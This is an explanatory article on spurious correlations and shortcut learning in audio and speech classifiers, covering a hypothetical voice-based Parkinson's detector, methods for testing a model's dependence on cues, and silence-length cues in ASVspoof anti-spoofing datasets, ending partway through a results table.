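# Spurious correlations in audio and other non-visual machine learning

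## What a spurious correlation is, and how a recording comes to carry one

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the data and the label a model has to predict. It comes from how people gathered the data and may not hold elsewhere. The best-known cases involve pictures. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that recognise cows on grassland but fail on a cow at the beach, because grass had predicted the label as well as the animal did. Spurious correlations also occur in sound recordings, body signals, molecules and patient records. They are easier to miss in sound, because few people who listen to a voice notice the faint noise of the room behind it, while anyone can see the grass in a photograph.

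An older name for the problem, the Clever Hans effect, comes from a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in front of audiences in early twentieth-century Germany. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching his trainer, who unknowingly gave away the answers through small movements. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Hans could not answer when he could not see the human's face. Researchers now use the term when a model gets its answers right by using a clue that nobody meant to give it.

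### A hum and a tremor

Suppose a research group wants software that detects Parkinson's disease from a short voice recording. It records patients in a neurology clinic room with a noisy ventilation unit and healthy volunteers in a quiet university office, and each group supplies half of the files. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024) describes separate rooms for patients and controls as common in medical datasets. The ventilation hum is in 95% of the patients' files and 5% of the volunteers', so the rule "hum means patient" is right for 95% of the collection. Parkinson's causes a tremor in the voice, and the rule "tremor means patient" is right for 80% of recordings, both in this collection and everywhere else. Later the software goes to family doctors' offices, where the hum is unrelated to whether a person has the disease,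 and the hum rule is right half the time.

A cue is any property of the input that lets someone predict the label better than by guessing. The hum and the tremor are both cues, but only the tremor is intended. The link between the hum and the diagnosis is the spurious correlation.

In this collection, the place of recruitment determines both which label a file is likely to carry and what noise is behind the voice, even though being in a clinic doesn't cause Parkinson's. A third factor like this, which influences both the label and the input and so links them, is called a confounder. Age could be another, since it raises the risk of the disease and also changes the voice. Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the misleading feature itself, which here would be the hum, but Steinmann and colleagues advise against this and reserve the word for its causal meaning.

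The hum is in the data whether or not any model uses it, and it becomes a shortcut when a trained model depends on it. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, give two conditions for a shortcut in detectors of synthetic speech, which also apply to the clinic example. The accidental feature must correlate with the label in the training data, and the model's internal representation of a recording must vary with that feature even when the intended evidence stays fixed. A model without the shortcut would represent two recordings with the same tremor alike, even if only one contained the hum.

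Statisticians use "spurious" more widely, for any correlation without causation. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because the moon affects both. Raising the tide would not brighten the sky, so the correlation is spurious in the causal sense, yet it is stable and could be useful. It is not spurious in the sense used here, because it does not depend on who collected the data. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, formally defines the spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the class. This definition fits the hum badly, because within the collection the hum predicts the diagnosis better than the tremor does. Steinmann and colleagues object to such definitions because even a perfect correlation can be spurious. They call a correlation spurious if it relies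 on features that are irrelevant to solving the task in the intended way. They also include correlations that exist outside the dataset, such as that between waterbirds and water. These also become a problem in the narrower sense used here when the pairing is more common in the collection than where the model is used.

### Why the held-out test looks fine

Before releasing the software, the group tests it on recordings chosen at random and kept out of training. Suppose there are 1,000 of these recordings and the two cues fail independently.

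| | Held-out test, same collection | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues right | 760 | 400 |
| Only the hum right | 190 | 100 |
| Only the tremor right | 40 | 400 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 100 |
| Score of a model that uses only the hum | 95% | 50% |
| Score of a model that uses only the tremor | 80% | 80% |

The held-out recordings come from the same clinic and the same office, so the hum predicts their labels as well as it did in training. As a result, the test ranks the wrong model, the one that uses the hum, first. The two rules disagree on 230 of the 1,000 recordings, and the hum is right on 190 of those. A larger test set from the same source would only give a more precise estimate of the hum model's 95% accuracy. Giving a model both cues and weighing them perfectly doesn't help either. The odds that the hum is right are 19 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for the tremor, so within this collection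 the ideal model follows the hum whenever the two conflict and gives exactly the same answers as the hum-only model. Training tends to settle on such cues even when they are not the stronger ones, but why it does so is a separate question.

The test set contains some evidence of which cue a model uses. In 50 recordings, the hum predicts the wrong label. The hum-only model gets none of these right, and the tremor-only model gets 40 right. But someone must already suspect the hum to pick out those recordings, and if the hum were perfectly linked to the label, no such recordings would exist.

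Lin, Jones and colleagues (2023) created a perfect spurious correlation in *Synthia's Melody*. They trained networks to tell major keys from minor ones in four-second computer-generated melodies. The accidental cue was timbre, since every major melody in training used a sine wave and every minor one a square wave. Accuracy stayed high on test melodies with the same pairing, but it was no better than guessing when timbre was unrelated to key and zero when the pairing was reversed, so the networks had learned nothing about keys. Because the melodies were synthetic, no unnoticed difference in microphone or room can explain the result.

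Results with real recordings are more mixed. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, trained classifiers on clips from AudioSet, a large collection of labelled everyday sounds, and picked the training clips so that one class always came with an unrelated sound. They measured recall, averaged over the target class and everything else so that guessing gives 0.5. A model trained on running liquid paired with a woman's voice scored 0.847 on test clips with the voice and 0.579 on clips without it. A second model, trained on clips without the voice, scored 0.829 on both sets, so the clips without speech were not simply harder. When dogs were paired with a ticking clock, the model scored 0.791 with the clock and 0.797 without it, so this spurious correlation apparently did not become a shortcut. Each test set had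 50 target clips, so a small dependence on the clock could have gone unnoticed, but not a drop as large as the one for liquid.

Two other faults can look like a shortcut. The first is leakage, where the test set contains information that the model could only have from training. If every participant had made ten recordings and the group had split the files at random, the same voices would be in both sets, and a model could score well by recognising people. Ferrer and colleagues list this among the common mistakes, along with scattering chunks of one long recording over both sets. Splitting by person prevents this leakage but does nothing about the hum, because the patients in the test set sat in the same room as those in the training set.

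Domain shift is a difference between training and later data that can harm a model whether or not it uses a shortcut. Suppose the family doctors sent their recordings over a telephone line that blurred the tremor. The tremor-only model might then drop from 80% to 70%, even though it uses no accidental cue. Rubio and colleagues insist on this distinction because a change of channel degrades almost any model, so the drop does not show that the model learned the wrong features. Lin and colleagues instead treat shortcuts as one part of the larger problem of shifting data. Both descriptions are fair, as the hum-only model also fails only when the data change, specifically when the link between hum and diagnosis changes.

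Published results are seldom given as plain accuracy. The equal error rate (EER) is a detector's error rate at the threshold where its false alarm rate equals its miss rate. Lower is better, and guessing gives 50%. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing again gives 50%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that the detector finds), and the score from guessing depends on how common each class is. A model that relies on a spurious correlation can score well on all three. On the held-out test, the hum-only model has an EER of 5%, an AUC of 95% and an F1 of 0.95.

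### From the room to the model

The hum is easy to imagine as a cue because people can hear it, but most of what a recording picks up before it reaches a model is less obvious.

A recording of speech also captures the room's background noise and echoes. The microphone adds some noise of its own and favours some frequencies over others, and its distance from the mouth changes the balance between voice and room. The gain setting then amplifies or reduces both voice and noise. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) examined which features drove a classifier on TORGO, a collection of speech from people with and without dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control. Features related to loudness mattered most. Dysarthria affects loudness, so the classifier may be responding to the disorder, but gain and microphone placement also affect loudness, and a classifier that receives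 only the finished file cannot tell these causes apart.

Storing the recording can also change it. Lossy formats such as MP3 discard detail that listeners are unlikely to miss, often at the highest frequencies. The telephone format μ-law compresses each sample to 8 bits, which increases quantisation noise, the small rounding error in every value. If the clinic had saved MP3 files and the university had not, a model could predict the diagnosis from the format alone.

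Someone usually trims the files as well. Trimming determines how much silence comes before the first word and whether the recording ends abruptly, and trimming to remove one spurious cue can introduce another. In the 2019 edition of ASVspoof, a benchmark for telling human speech from synthetic speech, the duration of silence was highly correlated with the label. *Complex-valued neural networks for voice anti-spoofing* (2023) therefore cut the silence from both ends of each recording and used a random two-second piece of the rest, so that a model could not learn from the position of the cut instead.

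A digital recording is a waveform, a list of numbers that follow the air pressure at the microphone. Speech researchers often use 16,000 numbers per second, which is enough to represent frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. A telephone recording with 8,000 numbers per second stops at 4,000 Hz, and converting it to 16,000 leaves the range between 4,000 and 8,000 Hz empty.

Many models do not take the waveform directly. They take a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis*, set out the procedure. Software cuts the waveform into overlapping frames of 10 to 30 milliseconds and fades each one out at its edges by multiplying it with a window function $w(n)$. A Fourier transform then gives the strength of each frequency $k$ in frame $f$:

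$$X_f(k) = \left| \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} w(n)\, x_f(n)\, e^{-j2\pi nk/N} \right|$$

Here $x_f(n)$ are the $N$ samples of the frame. Each frame becomes one column of the picture. A steady hum appears as a horizontal line across the whole picture, and a format that discards high frequencies leaves a blank strip along the top.

Speech systems usually go on to rescale the frequency axis to the mel scale, which imitates human hearing:

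$$f_{\text{mel}} = 2595 \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right)$$

On the mel scale, the range from 0 to 1,000 Hz takes up 1,000 units and the range from 7,000 to 8,000 Hz only about 138. The scale therefore represents a low hum in fine detail and the high-frequency traces of a codec more coarsely, but removes neither.

Newer systems often start with a pretrained encoder such as wav2vec 2.0, a network trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech to turn a waveform into a series of vectors. Developers then train a small classifier on those vectors, either keeping the encoder fixed ("frozen") or updating it at the same time ("fine-tuned").

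Such an encoder passes on much more than the words. Jouaiti and Ma tested wav2vec 2.0 on UCLASS, a collection of recordings of 128 people who stutter. The collection has no healthy speakers, so there was no diagnosis to predict, and they predicted the recording site instead. A classifier on the wav2vec 2.0 vectors identified the site with an F1 of 0.85 from the full recordings and 0.89 from only the stretches without speech, joined together. After noise reduction, the F1 for the stretches without speech fell to 0.66. The background noise evidently contained information about the site.

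### Sounds add up

Most objects in a photograph occupy their own region. A cow covers the grass behind it, so one can cut the cow out with a little work. Sounds in a recording have no such regions. *Audio Spectrogram Representations for Processing with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) calls sound objects "transparent" because several can have energy at the same frequency at the same moment, while a pixel almost always belongs to one object.

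The mixing recipe of Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026), in *SpurAudio*, a benchmark that puts everyday sounds on top of unrelated backgrounds, makes this explicit:

$$x_{\text{mix}}(t) = x_{\text{fg}}(t) + \alpha\, 10^{(L_{\text{fg}} - L_{\text{bg}} - \gamma)/20}\, x_{\text{bg}}(t)$$

$L_{\text{fg}}$ and $L_{\text{bg}}$ are the loudness of the foreground and background in decibels, and $\gamma$ is 8. When $\alpha$ is 1, the formula sets the background 8 decibels below the foreground, quiet enough not to drown it out but still audible. At every instant the mixture is a single number, the sum of the two sounds, and how much each sound contributed cannot be told from that number.

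A spectrogram partly separates the sounds in a recording, since a low hum and a high voice appear in different rows. Where they overlap, one cannot simply subtract the hum. The strength of the mixture at a given frequency depends on the phases of the two waves, which determine whether they reinforce or cancel each other, and an ordinary spectrogram discards phase. The background occurs alone during pauses, which is why silence comes up so often in research on speech.

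The contrast with pictures is limited, because a camera's compression or a lamp's tint also affects a whole image. Addition also makes experiments easier, because anyone who has the two sounds separately can put any foreground on any background and know exactly what changed, as Abu Ayoub and colleagues do.

### When silence is a symptom

Whether silence is a spurious cue for a speech model depends on which property of it the model uses. The length of the pauses between words comes from the speaker. People with dementia may pause for longer while they search for a word, and if they do, a dementia detector that measures pauses is working as intended. The length of the gap before the first word depends mostly on whoever started the recording, and any noise during either kind of silence comes from the room.

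Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, came close to separating the effect of recording noise from that of pauses. They used the Pitt corpus, in which people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy controls describe a picture. They cut out the silent stretches, joined those from each recording into one piece, and fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on the first 35 seconds. The model reached 98.9% accuracy, compared with 57.3% for the same procedure on a Mandarin dataset. Joining the silences destroys the pattern of pauses, though the total amount of silence could still show in the length of any piece shorter than 35 seconds. Length is an unlikely explanation, however, because accuracy on the Pitt silences fell to 63.1% after noise reduction and volume normalisation, which don't change the lengths. So the cue was mostly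 the noise or its level. The experiment did not test whether longer pauses are a usable symptom.

Lin and colleagues point out that a spurious cue need not be a problem if it is present at deployment as well as in training, though they think this unlikely in practice. If the clinic and the university went on recording the same kinds of people in the same two rooms, the hum-only model would keep its 95% accuracy and continue to beat the tremor-only model, even though it would only be detecting which room each recording was made in. On the numbers above, it stays ahead as long as the hum gives the right answer in more than 80% of the recordings in use.

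## How to tell whether a model depends on a cue

Three claims about the hum are easy to confuse. Availability means the hum predicts the diagnosis in the collection. Dependence means the trained model's answers change when the hum changes. Harm means the model makes more errors in use because it depends on the hum. A model may not depend on a cue that is available. For example, the classifier trained on recordings of dogs with a ticking clock could have used the clock but apparently did not. Dependence may also do no harm, since the hum-only model does well as long as the two rooms stay in use.

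One can establish whether a cue is available in the data without training a model. Rubio and colleagues, for example, measured eleven acoustic properties of every recording in collections of genuine and synthetic speech and checked how far the two kinds of speech differed on each. The most direct evidence that a trained model depends on a cue comes from an intervention, which deliberately changes one property of the input and holds the rest fixed. Rubio and colleagues derive this division from a causal graph of how fake speech comes about. Showing that a cue causes harm requires data from where people will use the model, as well as evidence of dependence, because domain shift can also increase errors.

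### Training on the cue alone

A cue-only test trains and tests a model on the suspected cue, with the intended content removed. A score well above chance shows that a model could use the cue to predict the label. The 98.9% accuracy on the joined silences of the Pitt corpus came from this kind of test. It does not show that a dementia detector trained on whole recordings uses the noise in the silences, because that detector would be a different model that could also use the speech.

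In natural language inference, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Models given only the hypothesis still beat guessing, partly because words such as "no" and "sleeping" are common in contradicting hypotheses. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) tested whether models trained on both sentences ignore the premise. They replaced each premise with one from a random other example. Almost any such pair is unrelated, so a model that uses the premise should switch to "neutral". They ran similar swaps on ten datasets from four tasks and checked 50 examples from each by hand. The expected answer was right in 92 to 100% of them.

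How often the models switched depended mainly on the dataset. GPT-3 responded less to the swap when its prompt contained more worked examples, even though its test accuracy rose. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion on a narrower set of data. It tested models on examples that a hypothesis-only model had got right, after editing the premises so that the correct answer changed. Models trained on both sentences still used the premise.

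A cue-only test can also miss a cue. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that some exploitable patterns are only visible in the full input. Suppose the Parkinson's group had recorded male patients and female volunteers in room A, and female patients and male volunteers in room B, in equal numbers. Neither the room's noise nor the speaker's sex would predict the diagnosis better than chance on its own, but together they would determine it. A cue-only test on the silences would score 50%, while a model trained on the whole recordings could reach 100% without detecting any symptoms.

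### Removing, swapping and adding the cue

Researchers can test whether a trained model depends on a cue by removing the cue from the test recordings and checking whether the model gets worse. But removal can also make the input unfamiliar. Speech with all its pauses cut out is unlike ordinary training data, and a model may fail on it for that reason alone. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023) describes the same ambiguity in images and proposes masking parts of the training examples too, so that masked input is no longer new to the model. The choice of replacement for the missing part also matters. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways of removing features and found that some left the input more unfamiliar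 than others.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes another remedy, which is to remove the feature from all the data and retrain the model. The altered data is then no longer unfamiliar to the model, but the retrained model is not the one originally in question. If its accuracy holds up, the removed feature may have been useless, or something else may carry the same information. For example, a filter could remove the hum from the clinic recordings but leave the echo of the clinic room.

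Swapping the cue for another of the same kind keeps the input closer to the training data than removing the cue does. Abu Ayoub and colleagues did this with background sounds. Their models had to learn each new class from one or five labelled clips and then recognise further clips of it. Accuracy was highest when the further clips had the same backgrounds as the labelled ones, lowest when their backgrounds also occurred with other classes, and in between when they had no background. With five labelled clips per class, a simple method that compares each clip with the average of each class fell from 95.3% to 87.0% after the swap, even though it used CLAP, a large pretrained audio encoder. Clips without background noise should be easier to recognise, so the lower accuracy on them than on clips with matching backgrounds suggests that the models depended on the backgrounds. Some of that difference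 may be due to unfamiliarity, because the labelled clips all had backgrounds.

Tests that add a cue have given the most extreme results. *Beyond Silence* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers applied MP3 compression to only the genuine speech, in both training and test data, and a detector of synthetic speech reached an equal error rate (EER) of 0%. When they instead compressed only the synthetic speech in the test data, the EER rose above 99%. A detector that had merely lost information would do no worse than guessing, which gives an EER of 50%, so this one must have depended on the compression. The experiment doesn't show whether real collections contain such a difference in compression.

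Some interventions hide the intended evidence along with the cue. Rubio and colleagues argue that later processing can mask the traces a speech synthesiser leaves in a waveform but cannot undo them. If a synthetic-speech detector makes more errors after someone filters out everything between 5,000 and 8,000 Hz, it may have lost a spurious cue or its best evidence of synthesis. Rubio and colleagues consider changing the silence around the speech a much cleaner test, since silence contains little of that evidence. But errors in their version of the test could have other causes. They added four seconds of silence or noise to the input of a detector that takes about four seconds of audio. This was far more than the training recordings contained, so the detector may have made errors because the padding was unfamiliar. Also, if the software pads the start of a recording and then crops it, hardly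 any speech remains.

An intervention doesn't have to target a particular suspected cue. Sturm tested music classifiers by making changes that should not affect the label, such as slight equalisation. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists these tests among the perturbation methods.

### Matching the groups

Some cues cannot be edited out of a recording. Age, for example, affects the whole voice. Researchers can instead select recordings so that patients and controls match on the suspected confounder, as a large study of COVID-19 detection from coughs did.

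This only works if the groups overlap. In the clinic example, one can't match on the place of recruitment, because no healthy volunteer came from the clinic, but one can match on the hum. Of the 1,000 held-out recordings, 475 from patients and 25 from volunteers contain it. Keeping 25 recordings with the hum and 25 without it from each group gives a test set of 100 in which the hum is unrelated to the diagnosis. On this set, the hum-only model drops from 95% to 50% and the tremor-only model stays at 80%. Matching discards nine tenths of the test data, however. With 100 recordings, each score has a margin of error of eight to ten points, which is small enough to tell 50% from 80% but not 75% from 80%.

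A drop in performance after matching is evidence that the model depended on the matched property or something correlated with it, but it doesn't show which. Matching on age, for instance, also balances every feature of the voice that changes with age. Matching doesn't control for unrecorded confounders, so a model that performs as well after matching on age and sex as it did before may still be relying on the acoustics of the recording room. The matched set may also be harder for legitimate reasons, for example if it excludes the oldest patients and they have the strongest tremors.

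### Testing on another collection

Running the model on recordings that other people made comes closer to measuring harm. But a worse score doesn't prove that there was a shortcut, because the new recordings may simply be harder. Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, separated these possibilities for detectors of synthetic speech. Let $E(A \to B)$ be the EER of a detector trained on collection $A$ and tested on collection $B$. Then

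$$\underbrace{E(A \to B) - E(A \to A)}_{\text{performance gap}} = \underbrace{E(B \to B) - E(A \to A)}_{\text{hardness}} + \underbrace{E(A \to B) - E(B \to B)}_{\text{difference}}$$

Hardness is how much worse detectors do on $B$ even when they are trained on $B$. Difference is the additional error on $B$ when they are trained on $A$ instead.

When Müller and colleagues cut the test recordings from eight seconds to a quarter of a second, the EER of the detector RawNet2 rose by 33.4 points, 30.4 from hardness and 3.0 from difference. They also tested detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake clips of public figures from the internet. The EER of a detector based on wav2vec 2.0 rose by 30.3 points, 30.2 of them from difference, and hardness accounted for practically nothing in the other three detectors either. The smallest detector's EER rose by 78 points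 on average, which put it far above 50%, as in the MP3 experiment. Whatever had marked speech as fake in training therefore apparently marked it as genuine in the new clips. Silence at the start and end of the recordings cannot explain this, because Müller and colleagues had trimmed it from all the data.

The difference component can increase without any shortcut, though, because a new synthesiser may leave genuine traces that the detector has never encountered. Müller and colleagues suggest that shortcuts are part of the explanation but do not test this. The split between the two components can also be misleading. If $B$ has its own spurious cues, a detector trained on $B$ scores well by using them. $B$ then looks easy, and the formula overstates how much of the gap is due to difference.

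A good score on the second collection is not conclusive either. If its makers also recorded patients in clinics and volunteers in offices, the same shortcut may work there.

### Which part of the recording mattered

Most of these tests require someone to suspect a cue first, so researchers use explanation methods to look for candidate cues. With audio, they usually mask parts of a recording, run the model on each altered version and work out which parts affect its output most. LIME, a widely used method, estimates each part's effect by fitting a simple linear model to the results.

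Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, divided recordings into 100-millisecond segments and made about 3,000 versions of each recording, masking random stretches with silence or noise. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the classifier's output from which segments were masked. They treated the segments that contributed most to the forest's predictions as the most important. On tasks where the location of the evidence was known, such as detecting the word "little" in a sentence, the forest did at least as well as the linear methods.

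They then created a shortcut in IEMOCAP, a collection of emotional speech, by adding one of 40 coughs at a random point in every "happy" utterance. The classifier's AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943. The explanations ranked the segments inside a cough above the rest with an AUC of 0.92.

In Bolaños and colleagues' example, a classifier trained on the original speech mostly responded to words such as "great", but the explanation also gave the cough some importance. They attribute this to the rarity of coughs in its training data. So a highlighted sound may be one that the model has learned to use or one that merely disturbs it. Telling which required a second model trained on clean data, which a developer with an accidentally contaminated dataset wouldn't have.

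Other tests of audio explanations have given conflicting results. *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?* (2023) tested a variant of LIME on the recognition of phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. The three segments that the variant ranked highest included the right one in 96% of cases. Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021), in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, got much worse results with a detector of singing. They altered music recordings in ways meant to be imperceptible to people but sufficient to flip the detector's answer, then used LIME to pick the three most important of 20 segments of the spectrogram. If LIME had picked the right ones, the alterations in those three segments alone should have flipped the answer. They did in only 21 to 53% of cases. In an easier trial, LIME correctly located shapes that Praher and colleagues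 had drawn on the spectrograms, so it would have passed a visual check. One likely reason for the conflicting results is that a phoneme occupies a single short stretch, while the alterations to the music can be spread across the whole excerpt.

Automatic checks of an explanation are no more reliable than checks by eye. "Faithfulness" scores measure how much masking an explanation's top-ranked segments lowers a model's output. In the 2025 experiments on drum recordings, SHAP, another explanation method, ranked first on this score but last when its explanations were compared with the actual positions of the drum hits.

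### From segments to named sounds

Listening to highlighted segments from hundreds of clips is slow. In 2026, Bolaños and colleagues added steps that turn the segments into words:

1. The random forest ranks the 100-millisecond segments of a clip, and the software silences all but the top tenth.
2. Six audio-language models, which take sound as input and answer in text, each describe what remains.
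3. For each of the six, a text-only language model reads the descriptions of 30 clips from a class and lists five concepts that recur in that class and not in others.
4. A concept stays on the final list if at least three of the six audio-language models led to it.

They tried this on the AudioSet classifiers from the previous section, which covered five pairs of target and accompanying sounds. The table gives recall, averaged as before, for models trained and tested with and without the accompanying sound.

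| Target and accompanying sound | Trained without, tested without | Trained without, tested with | Trained with, tested with | Trained with, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid, woman's voice | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.847 | 0.579 |
| Bird, wind | 0.762 | 0.845 | 0.889 | 0.713 |
| Car, man's voice | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.897 | 0.767 |
| Applause, laughter | 0.899 | 0.801 | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Dog, clock | 0.856 | 0.821 | 0.791 | 0.797 |

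The drop between the last two columns is statistically significant for every pair except dog and clock, so Bolaños and colleagues count four of the five shortcuts as learned.

These figures come from only about 50 target clips per test, a tenth of the 500 in each class. The clips of the other classes are the same in both tests, so the entire drop comes from the target clips. Because the measure averages two recalls, recall on the target clips fell by twice the amount in the table. For liquid, a drop of 0.268 means that the model missed about 27 more of the 50 clips when there was no woman's voice. The corresponding numbers are about 18 clips for birds, 13 for cars and 8 for applause. For dogs, the intervals that Bolaños and colleagues report are wide enough to include a dependence on the clock that makes the model miss about eight more clips.

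As with liquid, the models trained without the accompanying sound show whether one set of test recordings was harder than the other. The bird clips with wind were easier by 0.083 even for the model that had not learned to associate wind with birds, which accounts for nearly half of the 0.176 drop. The remaining 0.093 could be chance with test sets this small. For applause, the clips with laughter were harder for the model trained without laughter, so the drop of 0.075 probably understates the dependence.

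The concepts agreed with the recall figures in most cases. The final lists for the models trained with the accompanying sound included "Laughter" for applause, "Male Speech" for cars and "Speaking" for liquid. None of these appeared for the models trained without it. For birds, the list had only "Continuous Sound", so someone would have to listen to the clips to recognise the wind. One of the six audio-language models, Audio Flamingo Next, produced "Wind", but the rule that three must agree removed it. The list for dogs contained nothing related to clocks.

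### Cues that nobody suspects

In these experiments, the researchers knew which cue they were looking for. Bolaños and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their explanations would have exposed the coughs even to a developer who didn't know about them. A study of images gives some reason to doubt this. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained models on X-rays and photographs of dogs after adding a text tag, stripes or a blurred background to the images in one class. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who had not heard about possible spurious cues did not clearly reject the faulty models, whichever type of explanation they saw. Among participants who had heard about them, only those using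 one method clearly rejected the faulty models, and that method tests concepts the user has to specify in advance.

The methods that highlight parts of an image tended to highlight the tag even when the model did not use it, and they were unreliable for the blur. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results extend beyond images.

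The cues planted in audio so far have also been easy to find, because coughs, laughter and voices are distinct sounds with common names. The clinic's hum runs through the whole recording, so masking one segment leaves the cue in all the others and no segment stands out. The gain setting and the file format also affect the whole recording, and a model trained to describe sounds is unlikely to mention them. Nobody knows how many real cues a collection contains either, so finding three of four planted cues gives no estimate of the share of real ones that the method would find.

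An auditor who doesn't already know the cue also has to deal with false leads. For the applause model trained without laughter, the 2026 method listed "Beep". Four of the six audio-language models agreed on it, compared with three for "Applause". Bolaños and colleagues attribute the "Beep" result to music that the masking had cut off abruptly. They could check this because AudioSet labels the other sounds in each clip, and 15 of the 30 clips had labels related to music. Without such labels, an auditor would have to work out whether the model had learned to use a beep or the clips had never contained one.

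## Silence and recording source as cues in speech models

Speaker verification software checks whether a caller's voice belongs to the person the caller claims to be. An attacker can try to fool it with text-to-speech, which generates speech from written text, or with voice conversion, which makes one person's recording sound like someone else. An attacker can also use replay, which is playing a recording of the target through a loudspeaker. Researchers therefore train detectors to label recordings as genuine or fake, and many compare their detectors on datasets from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) write in *ASVspoof 2021* that the 2015 edition covered text-to-speech and voice conversion, the 2017 edition covered replay, and the 2019 edition covered all three, with replay in a separate part.

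Much of the research on silence uses the text-to-speech and voice-conversion part of the 2019 edition. Its genuine speech comes from a single corpus, VCTK, in which people read English sentences aloud. Six synthesis systems produced the fake speech for training, and thirteen produced the fake speech for the test. Eleven of the thirteen were not used in training, so a low test error should mean that a detector has learned something about synthesis in general.

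Accidental cues appeared as early as the first ASVspoof challenge. *STC Anti-spoofing Systems for the ASVspoof 2015 Challenge* (2015) describes an entry that checked each file for a run of zero-energy values and labeled any file containing one as fake, without using its classifier. The rule makes some sense because a microphone picks up some sound even in a quiet room, but an attacker could defeat it by adding faint noise.

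In the replay part of the 2019 edition, the fakes had more silence at the end than the genuine files. Chettri, Stoller and colleagues (2019), in *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification*, discovered this after training the same network twice, once on the first four seconds of each recording and once on the last four. The equal error rate (EER) was 10.8% for the first four seconds and 6.0% for the last four. Cutting the final silence from the test files raised the second network's EER to 19.8%. In the text-to-speech part of the same edition, silence at the ends is instead a sign of genuine speech, so the length of a silence is unlikely to be a general property of fakes.

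### One number per recording

Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, attribute the text-to-speech pattern to how developers prepare training speech. Developers usually cut out arbitrary silences because they make training harder, so the finished system produces files that start and stop with the words. Recordings of volunteers usually include a moment of silence before and after the speech. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, found that the median silence before the first word in the 2019 test files was 0.77 seconds in genuine files and 0.05 seconds in fakes.

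Müller and colleagues tested a small neural network whose only input was the length of that opening silence. Its equal error rate (EER) was 15.1% on the test set and 31.1% on the development set, whose fakes come from the same six systems as the training fakes. The cue was thus stronger in the test set than in training, because more of the test systems leave out the silence.

They also tested detectors that receive the whole recording. Trimming the silence from both ends of the test files raised the EER of an LSTM, a type of network that processes a sequence step by step, from 7.35% to 35.32%. Giving the detectors the length of the silence as an additional input did not improve the results, and they presume that the networks were already measuring it. The rise in EER could reflect the loss of this cue, but also the loss of any legitimate evidence in the silence and the difference between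 the trimmed files and the LSTM's training data.

### Length and content

Müller and colleagues accept that silence can be legitimate evidence. A recorded silence contains faint noise from the room and the microphone, which a synthesiser is unlikely to imitate perfectly. They object only to the difference in length. Liu and colleagues, who organised the 2021 edition, agree, calling the length of non-speech intervals "a database characteristic that should not serve as a cue for detection".

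Voice conversion helps separate the length of silences from their content, because it starts from a real recording and keeps its timing. In *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) used the proportion of silence in each 2019 file as the only detection score. The EER of this score was between 0.2% and 7.9% for the ten text-to-speech systems in the test set, but 46% to 47% for the three conversion systems, which is close to guessing. The researchers then trained a detector, SENet, on recordings with all the speech masked, leaving only the silences. Its EER was 6.2% for one of the conversion systems, A18. Since conversion preserves timing, SENet was probably detecting something in the silences other than their length. A second detector, LCNN, had an EER of 37.5% on the same fakes, so not every detector can use this evidence.

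The same experiments help answer the objection that trimming removes legitimate evidence. Zhang and colleagues retrained three detectors on recordings without silence, so that the trimmed test files resembled the training data. The table gives EERs on the full 2019 test set.

| Recordings | SENet | LCNN | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% |
| Silences replaced by zeros | 3.4% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
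| Speech masked, silences kept | 6.2% | 18.5% | 11.2% |
| Silences cut out in training and test | 20.1% | 26.4% | 21.0% |
| Silences cut out in the test only | 25.5% | 28.7% | 23.8% |

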